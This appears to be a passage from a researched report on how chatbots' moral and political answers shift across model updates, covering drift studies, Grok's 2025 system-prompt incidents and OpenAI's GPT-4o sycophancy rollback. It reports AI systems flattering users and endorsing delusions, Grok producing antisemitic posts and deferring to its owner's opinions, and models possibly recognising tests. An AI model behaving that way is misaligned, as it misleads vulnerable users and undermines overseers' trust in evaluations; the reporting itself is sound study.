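Larger jumps appear between whole generations of a model. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited twelve open models, three successive generations each from the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests, in three prompt formats. Between neighbouring generations, scores changed by 8.0 points on average, up or down. To estimate the effect of chance, the study also simulated models whose true accuracy stayed the same, and their scores differed by 2.2 points.

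Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. For example, one version of Qwen answered 51.3 percent of the truthfulness questions correctly, and its successor answered 24.7 percent. But the tests measured truthfulness, social bias and safety, and Fan and colleagues limited their conclusions to small open models. The result supports their advice to retest a model after each release, but it can't show how much ChatGPT's answers about euthanasia change from one version to the next.

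According to Kaplan, Naser's 2026 study traces changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan lists it among several studies that do not state the smallest change they could have detected, so any small differences it reports between editions call for caution.

### Which way the answers move

Tests of OpenAI's models give conflicting results on whether updates shift moral answers in a consistent direction. A consistent shift would raise a more specific concern than the fact that answers change.

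Aksoy and colleagues gave political questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, collecting 4,000 answers with several versions of their prompts. The newer models appeared less left-leaning, although they still gave answers typical of a progressive personality. Because the study was about politics, its finding applies to moral questions mainly where politics and morality overlap.

A second study seems to find the reverse. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which explains moral judgments in terms of separate concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenes, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scene, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. In another,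 an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. For some models he used the probabilities they assigned to each rating, which removes much of the chance variation, and for the others he averaged ten answers per scene.

The models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a nationally representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Kirgis interprets this as a liberal slant, because research on moral foundations theory finds that liberals put the most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the concerns more equally. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models differed more from the American sample.

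Kirgis compared models of different sizes as well as different ages, so his finding is not strictly about updates. The sample comes from a survey published in 2015, and American opinion may have changed since. He calls his results preliminary. He suggests that models may judge disloyalty leniently because developers train them to value honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They placed both on the same scale of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, security and self-direction. They conclude that as developers release new generations, the models' answers concentrate around a narrower set of values, a pattern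 they call crystallisation.

Zhang and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's chat models don't fit well with a picture of increasing concentration. The spread of answers grew from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. That picture starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model that predicted text and was never an assistant. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may account for much of the narrowing, since Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training concentrated a model's answers.

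The figures also don't show OpenAI's models moving away from humanity as a whole. GPT-3.5 Turbo's distance from the human average was 1.079, GPT-4o's was 0.952 and GPT-5's was 0.974. The two newer models are slightly closer than the oldest, though all three distances are well above the average distance between people, which was 0.527.

These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, since political positions, judgments of small wrongs and broad values are different things. But they make it hard to say that updates are moving OpenAI's models in one moral direction, because the apparent direction depends on the questionnaire.

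### A reversal under an unchanged name

The comparisons so far used versions with different names or dates. The most striking evidence that answers can change when the name does not comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at Princeton University and Sam Paech, who created the SpiralBench test. The researchers tested sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, not moral verdicts.

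Each test was a 20-turn conversation in which another model, Kimi K2, played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or homemade science. The researchers ran 14 opening prompts on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat page and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every chat-page message across by hand. Human graders and GPT-5 then scored each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

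Paech tested models with 14 prompts in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues ran the same prompts through the API in early October on models with the same names. The model called "gpt-5-chat-latest" produced roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly ten times as much good as bad in October.

Different people ran the two rounds, which could explain the difference, but this is less likely because GPT-4o's scores barely changed between August and October. The comparison also used a fixed, dated version of GPT-5 as the grader. Still, each model had only 14 conversations, and a small early difference can grow over 20 turns because each reply influences what the simulated user writes next. Running the whole set twice on each model in the same week would have shown how much variation to expect by chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large,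 but the exact size of the reversal is uncertain.

OpenAI may have announced this update. On 3 October, at about the time of the second round, it announced an updated GPT-5 Instant for sensitive conversations, and developers accessed that model under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest". A developer who kept using that name and missed the announcement would have had no warning that the behaviour had changed.

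The study also found that the chat page and the programming interface behaved differently, even though OpenAI presents the models behind them as matching. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the programming interface as on the chat page, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat page did slightly worse. The chat page can add a system prompt, filters and a router, and Kirgis and colleagues note that researchers cannot test the router at scale through the programming interface.

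A researcher can't correct for the gap with a fixed adjustment because it changed direction between the two models. Kirgis's own earlier study of moral foundations, like most large tests of models, used programming interfaces, so it measured something close to, but not the same as, the assistant people use. Few researchers test the chat page because they would have to copy messages by hand.

Moral answers could change in the same way as the behaviours in this study. A version that flatters users would probably be more willing to tell a man he was right to cut off his brother, and less likely to ask for the brother's side, than a version that pushes back. This is an inference, and testing it would require the same study design with moral questions.

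### Models that give stable moral answers

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues found that models' moral answers are fairly steady. They gave 90 short moral scenes to GPT-4, DeepSeek V-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and Claude through each model's public chat page. Each chatbot rated every scene five times within five hours, in a different order each time. Agreement between single runs ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4, where 1 is perfect agreement.

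The average hides large differences between topics. Ratings of scenes about sanctity, which concern acts people find degrading, were consistent, with scores between 0.60 and 0.90. Gemini's ratings of disloyalty scored only 0.05, so one run was almost no help in predicting the next. The number of answers a researcher needs therefore depends on the topic as well as the model.

The researchers told each chatbot that its answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have raised the agreement a little. More importantly, five runs in one afternoon measure chance variation in a single version. They show that a model can have a recognisable moral profile, which any later comparison needs as a baseline, but not whether that profile stays the same after an update.

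*The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (2025) describes the moral coherence of GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek as a stable characteristic rather than a short-term fluctuation. Its evidence is a strong negative correlation (−0.81) between ethics and toxicity scores, meaning that answers with higher ethics scores tended to be less toxic. This correlation doesn't show stability over time, because it could be just as strong if both scores changed every month.

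Studies that did compare versions provide better evidence of stability. GPT-4's driving choices barely changed over ten months, and successive releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made similar choices. All four chatbots in Han and Chua's test kept the same overall type. Some developers' updates have therefore left their models' moral answers mostly unchanged.

### What questionnaires miss

Nearly all of these researchers made models pick from fixed options, which makes the answers easy to count but unlike the ones people receive. As Oh and Demberg point out, users don't ask for opinions through multiple-choice surveys. They cite work by Röttger and colleagues showing that a model can answer differently when asked directly whether it supports a policy than when given a hypothetical scenario about the same policy. They also cite researchers who found that models changed their answers when the end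 of the prompt changed from "Answer?" to "Answer:".

Forced-choice tests also prevent a model from giving the balanced description that OpenAI asks for on contested questions. They therefore can't show whether such a description favors one side, or whether a model's choice is a firm judgment or a guess.

Different questionnaires also do not necessarily measure the same thing. Oliver and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on a questionnaire about abstract moral principles did not correlate with their ratings of concrete scenes, although both tests come from moral foundations theory. In another study they cite, neither score predicted which of two moral statements a model would choose. Oliver and colleagues find some divergence unsurprising because the two tests require different kinds of judgment. A shift between versions on one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about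 the advice a user would get. The language of the prompt can also change the results.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Kaplan checked for this by having other models rate how test-like his questions looked. Answers to the most test-like questions changed no less than answers to the rest. But he doesn't rule the problem out, and a moral questionnaire that psychologists have used for decades is easier to recognise than a new one.

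### How large version effects are beside wording and chance

The studies use different scales, so the sizes below are only comparable within a row.

| Study | What differed | Size of the difference | Result when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Nothing: one model sampled twice | — | About 3 points in a typical case |
| Han and Chua | Claude 4 and 4.1; ChatGPT 4o and 5 | 5.4 points down; 4.4 points up | Runs varied by 1.1 to 2.9 points (standard deviation) |
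| Fan and colleagues | Neighbouring generations of small open models | 8.0 points on average | 2.2 points in simulation |
| Kirgis and colleagues | One model name, August and October 2025 | Mostly bad behaviour became mostly good | No null test; GPT-4o's scores barely changed |
| Oh and Demberg | Only the labels on the options | Choices often reversed | Original results reproduced almost exactly |

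Chance is the easiest of the three influences to deal with, because researchers can reduce it by repeating the questions until the effect of a new version is usually clear. On the averaged scores in the table, version effects were two to four times as large as the variation expected by chance, so they are real but often modest. Individual preferences sometimes changed far more, as with Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the uneven labels leave some doubt about that case.

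The wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than an update does. Changing a label with no moral meaning reversed some choices, and none of the updates Han and Chua tested had as large an effect. Oh and Demberg tested models from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. Until researchers test newer models, a 5-point difference between two versions on a single wording is weak evidence that the model's moral view has changed. A careful study would ask each question in several ways and count a change only if it appears in most of them.

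People word their questions in thousands of ways, so some of the influence of wording will cancel out across a large population. But a version effect that persists across wordings would push everyone's answers in the same direction, so even a 5-point shift would change the overall mix of answers people receive.

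## Reported cases: Grok and ChatGPT updates from 2025 onwards

No single user could notice a 5-point shift in how often a model approves of euthanasia. The changes reported in the news in 2025 and 2026 were much larger, and users or reporters noticed most of them by seeing strange answers, not by running tests.

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (statement reproduced in 404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 2025). Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made the change.

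For a few hours, users who asked Grok about a baseball player or a picture of a dog received paragraphs about the supposed mass killing of white farmers in South Africa. When users told Grok it was off topic, it apologised and then returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the pattern, and other news outlets confirmed it the same week. xAI restored the earlier prompt, and X appears to have deleted many of the replies.

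Not all of the replies endorsed the claim. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes one that called it "highly debated", cited a campaign group's murder figures and then reported that South African courts had called the idea "imagined". Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had organised or sponsored such killings. The reply resembled the balanced description that OpenAI wants for euthanasia, but the evidence doesn't support this claim. An update can mislead people by making an assistant treat a settled question as contested, even if the assistant doesn't take a side.

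A day later, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying that politics might have influenced the number. NDTV quotes an instruction from that period for Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The Decoder suspected that this instruction had affected the Holocaust answer without xAI intending it, though xAI had not confirmed a link. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

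xAI said that the employee had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. It promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders could now read later edits for themselves.

### Musk's complaints and the July instructions

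In June 2025 Grok told an X user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. According to The Decoder, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also pledged to retrain it to answer divisive questions more to his liking, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect" but true statements to use as training material. Czopek found several false claims among the replies, including one that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

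In the first change, made over the 4 July weekend, xAI used the system prompt to instruct Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that by Tuesday, users were circulating an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

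Grok's answer on political violence changed too. Under its May instructions, it declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July instructions, it replied that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". The June answer was about how deadly the incidents were, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. But Grok had switched to a measure that favoured the other side, and a reader who saw only the July answer would not have known about the other measure.

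In the same month, Grok's answer on the biggest threat to Western civilisation changed from misinformation to low fertility. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) notes that the new answer matched Musk's support for higher birth rates.

### The antisemitic posts and the reversals that followed

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok's replies on X. xAI said the change unexpectedly brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The next day Grok made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread screenshots, and xAI says it noticed the replies that morning. It disabled the bot 16 hours after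 the change, which would be about 3 p.m.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which one produces an effect, and blamed three instructions. Two were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to reply like a human while keeping the exchange engaging. The third described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to put engaging the user above its other values, so that it echoed whatever hatred was already in the thread.

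Other accounts put more weight on the holiday weekend edits. Czopek reports that the offensive posts followed xAI's published instruction about politically incorrect claims, and quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, who said that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". Both explanations could be true, since both sets of instructions could have been active at once. Which instructions caused the posts matters for judging intent, because xAI wrote the weekend instructions on purpose and says it restored the older ones by mistake.

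xAI then changed direction several times in a week. It removed the old instructions and told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" while assuming bias in the media and on X, The Decoder reported. The first update after the scandal moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, according to heise online, and a few days later xAI reversed that as well. On 8 July Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July, with new instructions to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that there were scientifically only two. On 15 July xAI brought back the permission to make politically incorrect claims.

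On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (post reproduced in Maginative, 2025). The foundation model is the trained model that receives the system prompt. Musk promised that the next one would be better.

### The New York Times test

The New York Times tested the effect of these edits by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under xAI's successive system prompts. Its reporters used Grok's programming interface and analysed thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

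By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions (at least 21), especially those on government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third (about 14), mostly on social issues, which leaves about six at most that had not moved. Accounts of the social questions differ slightly, as The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on them, while the Times, as quoted by FlowingData, writes that the answers had moved left.

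The method has a clear advantage over screenshots because the questions stayed the same while the instructions changed. But survey questions sent through the programming interface don't come with a thread of hostile posts, so the test could not have reproduced the 8 July replies, which xAI attributed to Grok copying the tone of the thread. It would also have missed any retraining between one prompt and the next. The published counts show which way each answer moved but not how far.

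The wording of xAI's instructions helps explain why the company could not control their effect well. The instructions covered sources and offence but contained no position on abortion, so Grok's answers on abortion presumably depended on what its training had linked to distrust of the media. An instruction to speak plainly may have caused the leftward shift by removing hedging and exposing whatever lean the training had left. The Times's figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

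The May edit failed differently. The instruction was narrow, and Grok did discuss the subject its editor had chosen, but it did so in replies to posts about baseball. A specific instruction can determine what a model says about a topic without making clear when the model should raise it.

The Times also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", a product for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and were similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that the public Grok's slant came more from xAI's instructions than from the model's weights. The similarity may also be what Musk meant by garbage in the foundation model, since he regards the rival chatbots as left-leaning.

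A researcher who tested only the unprompted version of Grok that summer could have found it fairly neutral throughout, while users on X saw its answers about gender reverse within three days.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

On 9 July, xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 while it was still changing the prompt. Users soon found that when they asked the new model about abortion, immigration or the war in Gaza, its visible reasoning included searches for Musk's posts on X. Willison reproduced the behaviour by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

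Nobody had instructed Grok to do this. Its prompt called for sources representing all parties, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Willison thought Grok had inferred from its ownership whose opinion it should hold. The wording of the question also mattered. When a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it drew on a range of sources and set out arguments for and against. Grok did not search for Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

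The behaviour lasted about six days in its original form. On 15 July xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In a second addition, xAI told Grok not to search the web or X for questions about its own identity or preferences, and later added "even when asked", as Willison (2025) recorded from the published prompts. The prompt could forbid the search, but the inclination to defer to the owner came from training, and xAI said that it was also working on a fix to the model itself.

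MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* noted that the same revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims. The instruction about independence did not permanently stop Grok from favoring Musk. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* reported a later episode in which Grok also rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

### Grok 4.20, advertised by its answers

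xAI apologised for some of Grok's answers in 2025, then used others as advertising in early 2026. When xAI began rolling out a test version of Grok 4.20, Musk praised it as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). His screenshots showed Grok answering "No", ChatGPT and Claude answering yes, and Gemini calling the matter complex.

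Other posts compared the chatbots on whether President Trump was right to authorise that year's strike on Iran. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Claude and Gemini answered that the question was too nuanced for a yes or no. When asked whether Trump is racist, Grok answered "No" and the others declined to answer yes or no.

These questions are contested, and Grok gave verdicts where at least some of its rivals would not. But the screenshots are weak evidence about the update. They compare different companies' models at one moment and leave out the previous version of Grok, which may have given the same answers. They also come from people with an interest in the result, who could choose which questions and attempts to post. Demanding a one-word answer distorts the comparison too. OpenAI's sample answer to a user who insists on a side was an imaginary coin flip, so ChatGPT's "no" on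 Iran could have been close to random.

A spokesperson told Miller that xAI had built Grok 4.20 to deliver "unfiltered, evidence-based answers", and called it the only "non-woke" AI in existence. Because xAI promoted Grok's default moral answers as a feature, users had no fault to report and the company had no reason to reverse anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In ChatGPT's best-documented failure, the model began flattering users without changing any stated position. OpenAI started rolling out a retrained version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) reported that users said it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

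Many people ask an assistant moral questions by telling stories about themselves. For example, a man might describe a falling-out with his brother and ask whether he was right to cut him off. If the assistant encourages his anger, it has made a moral judgment.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and paying users later on 29 April. The update was therefore in use for up to five days.

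OpenAI has explained the cause. The training that makes preferred answers more likely combines several reward signals, which might reward correctness, safety or agreement with the Model Spec, and developers decide how much weight each one carries. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

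OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem mainly to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account describes an interaction between several changes, which is more worrying for anyone trying to predict an update's effect.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Only some of the staff who tried the model by hand raised a concern, saying its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

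User trials are a poor safeguard against both flattery and shifts in moral answers because they detect only changes that users dislike. If an update made ChatGPT slightly more favourable to euthanasia, and trial users found its answers just as pleasant, the results would give OpenAI no reason to delay it.

OpenAI did not announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It now says that it will announce even subtle updates and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

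### The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT. Willison wrote that there was no transition period, and that once an account received GPT-5, its old GPT-4o conversations opened in the new model. OpenAI announced the change prominently, but many users had not expected to lose the old model as soon as they got the new one.

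Users almost immediately filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit with complaints. Some had lost a working routine, and others something closer to a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on. Within days he promised to bring GPT-4o back, and by 12 August it was available again to all paying users, but not to people on the free plan. He promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal, and OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT six months afterwards.

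The complaints Platformer quotes are about warmth and reliability, and none mentions a moral answer. Yet in tests that same month, Han and Chua found that ChatGPT's rankings of moral considerations had changed between the two models. Protests are therefore a poor guide to which part of a model's behaviour has changed. Users can notice a loss of warmth in a single conversation, but noticing a different approach to moral dilemmas requires comparing the two models on the same dilemma.

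People's attachment to GPT-4o also drew attention to the routing of sensitive messages to reasoning models, which *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) had announced on 2 September. By 28 September, GPT-4o users were reacting strongly enough that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had to explain the system publicly. He said OpenAI had started testing it and that it could switch models for a single message mid-conversation (Willison, 2025).

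### Answers to people in distress, October 2025

On 3 October OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version it had retrained to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers and rating the model's replies. The new version was meant to recognise signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking, and to avoid encouraging people to rely on it emotionally.

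OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives examples of the replies users should now see. If someone says they prefer talking to an AI over real people, ChatGPT thanks them and says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those people. If someone believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT says plainly that this is impossible and suggests people to contact. The first reply involves a moral judgment about how much a person owes to and needs from other people. Most people would probably agree with it, but some lonely users may not.

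OpenAI estimated that the new version gave 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its standards. The figure combines three kinds of conversation, and OpenAI measured each in three ways.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in actual use, against the August GPT-5 | Fall as clinicians rated it, against GPT-4o | Score on an automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
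| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most independent of the three measures and show the smallest gains, although they compare the new version with a different predecessor than the other two measures do. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The automated scores need the most caution because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The old model was bound to score low, and a new one that failed on different cases would look like an improvement.

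The estimates from actual use depend on finding rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. It also judged which responses were "unsatisfactory" by its own guidelines, which it had just rewritten, so its results partly measure how well the model had learned the new rules.

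Even so, the improvement was probably large. All three measures moved in the same direction, and the improvement agrees with the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in the model's handling of delusions between August and October. Accuracy on a test of factual questions fell from 46 to 44 percent, and the score for avoiding extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925, but differences that small could be chance. OpenAI did not withdraw this update.

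### Which changes become cases

Users and reporters found most of these cases by looking, and some kinds of change are much easier to see than others. Grok replies in public on X, so thousands of people can read a single bad answer and share it. ChatGPT's answers are private, so a user who gets an odd one can't easily tell whether others got the same. This difference, xAI's frequent edits, and its owner's habit of announcing them probably all help explain why so many of the known cases involve Grok.

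Changes that offend people are also more likely to be reported. Grok's praise of Hitler was news within a day. If the same edit had instead made it slightly more willing to approve of euthanasia, few users would have had a reason to take a screenshot. When OpenAI tested safety summaries, a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise dangers that emerge gradually, everyday answers with and without them stayed broadly comparable, and people showed no meaningful preference between them. That is reassuring about a safety feature, but users might also fail to notice a change in a moral default.

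Little is also publicly known about updates that caused no major problems. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little about what changed. It is impossible to estimate from the known cases how often updates alter moral answers, because nobody has counted the updates that left them unchanged.

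Some changes persist after they appear to have been reversed. xAI removed its February 2025 instruction shielding Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. But The Decoder reported that in April Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. Retraining or some other control may have been the cause. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when a critic asked the company to be more open about such controls.

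## How many people receive the new answers, and how quickly

When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. By the autumn of 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to a table of the company's announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the figure on 2 December. An update to a model that most of these people use could reach hundreds of millions, though far fewer would get a different moral answer.

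### What the user counts measure

Weekly counts overstate the number of people a little. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) explain in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, that a person with two accounts counts twice, and so does someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in and clears their browser's cookies. They put the 700 million weekly users of July 2025 at about 10 percent of the world's adults. At the same ratio, 1.2 billion weekly users would be about 17 percent.

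Its users are unusually young. Among adults, users under 26 sent nearly half of the messages. Use also grew faster in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones.

Rival companies mostly publish monthly counts, which are larger than weekly counts because they include people who came only once or twice. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's app reached 1 billion monthly users in May 2026. ChatGPT did not reach 1 billion weekly users until August. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives monthly figures of 1 billion for Google's Gemini app, more than 1 billion for Meta AI and more than 100 million for the search assistant Perplexity. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, without separating consumers from businesses. So a change to Claude's default answer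 on euthanasia would probably reach far fewer people than the same change to ChatGPT's.

### How often people ask moral questions

No company has published the share of conversations that concern contested moral questions, and the best-known usage study was not designed to measure it. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. None of the categories is for moral or political questions, so the model might have classified a question about whether doctors should help patients die as specific information, tutoring or argument generation.

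The category closest to moral questions, relationships and personal reflection, accounted for 1.9 percent of messages. At that rate, it would include about 340 million of the 18 billion messages users were sending each week. Another 8.5 percent asked for general how-to advice. Some messages in both categories must have raised moral questions, but many would not have. The sample excluded users under 18, people who were not signed in and conversations that users had deleted. If people are more likely to delete embarrassing conversations, the study undercounts those in which they ask whether they have behaved badly.

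Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, one per user. In about 6 percent of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76 percent of these. Ethics was one of five smaller categories, and Anthropic doesn't give its share. The smallest of the four large categories had 11 percent, so ethics had at most that, or fewer than 1 in 150 of all conversations.

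That limit covers only part of the subject. Anthropic filed each conversation under its main topic, so a question about whether to forgive an unfaithful husband would probably go under relationships. It also excluded requests for opinions on general questions, so "Should I move my mother into a care home?" would count but "Is euthanasia wrong?" would not.

Business Ghana's *Low usage of AI for companionship* reports that an earlier Anthropic study put emotional support and personal advice at 2.9 percent of Claude conversations. A later study's figure of 6 percent doesn't show that such use doubled, because the earlier study covered conversations that arose from emotional or psychological needs, while the later one included questions about jobs and money.

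A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of users. In July 2025 the average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week (18 billion ÷ 700 million), so a topic that made up 1 percent of messages could come up in a given week for as many as a quarter of users, if each raised it only once. Surveys of users give higher figures. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 percent of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12 percent said they never did. But 43 percent of the participants used chatbots several times a day, so the result probably doesn't hold for everyone with an account.

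English-language categories may also miss some moral questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title as Chatterji's, found that religion was one of ten themes in ChatGPT conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and that older users raised it more often than younger ones. Someone who asks whether Islam permits a particular kind of loan is asking a moral question, even if a classifier files it under finance.

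### How a new version reaches users

A company can release a new version to all users at once, or in stages by share of users, subscription plan or country. The table gives the timing of four OpenAI releases.

| Release | Who received it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users generally | Two days, and about 24 hours to reverse |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Each account in turn, across the plans | GPT-4o disappeared from an account when GPT-5 arrived, and returned for paying users within five days |
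| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | Free plan and Go, a cheaper paid plan | Within a week |
| "Dots" (personal agents), September to December 2026 | Pro and some business plans first, then Plus; Europe later than other regions | About two months |

The number of people who receive a model's new answers depends mostly on which subscription plans use that model. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while Luna became the default for everyone on Free and Go. Roughly 100 million of the 1.2 billion users were paying, so at least eleven in twelve were on plans that used Luna by default. A change to Luna's moral answers could reach over a billion people, while the same change to Sol would reach fewer than 100 million.

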